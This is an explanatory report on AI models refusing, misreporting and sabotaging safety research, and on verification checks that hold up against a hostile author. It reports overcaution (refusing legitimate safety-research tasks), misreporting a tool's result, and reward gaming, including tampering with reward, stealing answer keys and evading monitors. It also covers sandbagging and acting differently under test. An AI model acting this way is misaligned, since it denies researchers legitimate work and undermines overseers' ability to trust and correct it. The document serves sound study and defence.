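The UK's AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and found no instances of sabotage. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but it was better than both at recognizing tests when asked. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

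AISI warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Anthropic had tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions in this way, but the model performed so far below its apparent ability that Anthropic lost confidence in the results, and it had no other test ready. Apollo Research saw no severe misalignment in brief testing, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often talked about being tested.

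Results for other models are similar. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of research. A model that never starts sabotaging may still join in, as the agents with the shared notebook did. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) therefore used two tests on four Claude models. One gives a model opportunities to sabotage research, and the other places it partway through work where sabotage has already begun and checks whether the model continues the sabotage.

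Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that an Anthropic audit identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so this result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure by models acting as autonomous agents in simulations. According to Anthropic's summary, the models came from several developers, and their failures included sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. False labels are especially harmful to measurement because researchers may treat them as correct answers when testing other code. These case studies show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

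### Refusals and misreported results

Models refuse to help with safety research much more often than they sabotage it. In Anthropic's test of reasonable requests for help with safety research, Opus 4.6 refused 14%, compared with around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In AISI's test, Opus 4.6 refused 26%, Opus 4.5 60% and Sonnet 4.5 62%. Opus 4.6 still refused tasks presented as safety research more often than the same tasks presented as general research.

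A user asked Opus 4.6 for code to make evaluation prompts more realistic, so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 declined on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. Anthropic suspected that this might not be the real reason and examined the model's activations. It found signs that the model represented the request as harmful, but no signs that the stated reason was deceptive.

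People can miss a refusal in an automated pipeline that they would notice in conversation. Suppose an agent has to write 100 test prompts and refuses to write 14 of them. If the script drops the refusals and continues, the evaluation will lack the prompts the agent found most objectionable, which may be the most important ones.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what its tools returned. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced this to an answer the model had worked out before using the tool, so the substitution was probably not deliberate deception. But the model's activations afterwards suggested that it recognized the statement as misleading.

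An agent that expects a harm rate of 3% might report 3% even though its script returned 8%. This would be a serious problem in research, where the unexpected number may be the discovery. Researchers can avoid this error by copying results from the program's saved output instead of the agent's summary.

### Hacker-Opus and the grader

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of the November study to a stronger model. They trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew a model could cheat. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what normal training might produce if Anthropic had made little effort to prevent cheating.

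Hacker-Opus did serious harm in simulations when doing so could raise its score. It attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before it learned to cheat in training never made an unauthorized attack, which suggests that this training caused the change. But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader and where misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research.

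Unlike Hacker-Opus, the November model sabotaged research, and the two models' different goals may explain why. Weakening a detector helps a model whose goals include cheating later. Hacker-Opus's only goal seemed to be reward on its current task, so weakening a tool that researchers would use afterwards would not have helped it. One model also started from a version that had only learned to predict text, and the other started from a later stage of development.

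The absence of sabotage is only partly reassuring. Qi and colleagues warn that normal alignment evaluations barely detect Hacker-Opus's misalignment, so similar evaluations could also miss a tendency to sabotage research. According to thezvi, Hacker-Opus cheated much less on one set of impossible programming tasks when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating, while the original version's behaviour hardly changed.

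A model like Hacker-Opus could also corrupt measurements even if it had no goal of harming safety research. Many research tasks now come with an automatic score, as the search for harmful training data did. If a new probe is scored on its accuracy, a model that optimizes only for the score could raise it by letting the test texts into the training set, which would give the researcher a false result.

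### Checks that work against a hostile author

Many checks that catch honest mistakes assume that the author isn't trying to defeat them.

| Check | When the author wants a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Tests the author can read | Fail, because wrong code can satisfy them |
| Tests the author can edit | Fail, because the author can change the expected answers |
| The author's summary or chosen examples | Fail, because the author can leave out the problem |
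| Reading the code | Weak, since reviewers miss many deliberate flaws |
| Hidden known answers | Work if the program can't distinguish them from real data |
| An independent rerun | Works if the second author shares no code, notes or aims with the first |
| A formal proof | Works for whatever the specification covers, if someone else wrote it |

Visible tests are already unreliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that agents often write the tests' expected answers directly into their code or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes despite instructions not to. It also quotes a finding that 72% of cheating episodes include an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning would therefore expose many cases, but more than a quarter would contain no such justification.

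*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models many opportunities to cheat at programming problems, looks for cheating with hidden tests, model judges, a check for edited test files and human review. Combining these methods makes sense because each can miss cheating that another finds. For example, a check for edited test files misses an agent that only reads the file and copies its answers, but a hidden test with new inputs would catch it because the copied answers would be wrong.

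Hidden examples with known answers would also have been a good check on the weakened detector. Suppose the researchers keep 100 transcripts of known cheating that the detector's author has never seen. A sound detector catches about 90, and one with half the sensitivity catches about 45. But if the author disabled detection of only one type of cheating, found in five of the transcripts, the total would fall to about 85 or 86, which could easily be chance because the standard error is 3.

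Counting each type separately makes the fault obvious. A detector that catches 90% of every type would miss all five transcripts only once in 100,000 tries. The researchers should mix the hidden transcripts into the real data so that the program can't treat them differently. They also need some transcripts without cheating, to measure false alarms.

Independent reruns work best when sabotage is occasional. If five separate runs of the November model each write a detector, there is a 47% chance that at least one is sabotaged, but only a 1.4% chance that three or more are. Comparing all five on the same transcripts would usually expose a sabotaged detector because its results would differ from the others. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. A shared notebook could spread one agent's decision to all five, and a model that sabotaged every run would leave no unsabotaged version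 for comparison. In these cases, a person or another developer's model should write the second version.

### Finding work that nobody did

These checks test whether submitted work is correct, so none of them would have found the missing work in the August case. Even if all the agents' datasets were sound, the researchers needed to know how much of the original task the agents were still attempting.

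They could have counted new techniques in addition to scoring the datasets. The count would probably have stopped rising soon after the agents changed course, even though the scores looked normal. But it would not have shown whether the agents had stopped trying or had run out of ideas, so someone would still have had to read the notebook. Agents that know about the count can also inflate it easily by presenting small variations as new techniques.

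Agents have a harder time hiding weak effort on a research problem whose solution is known but unpublished. Suppose a team has found a technique by hand and knows that capable agents normally rediscover it within a day. If a new group of agents works for three days without finding it, the team has reason to investigate before trusting their other negative results. But the agents must not be able to recognize the problem as a test, or they may work harder on it than on the real research.
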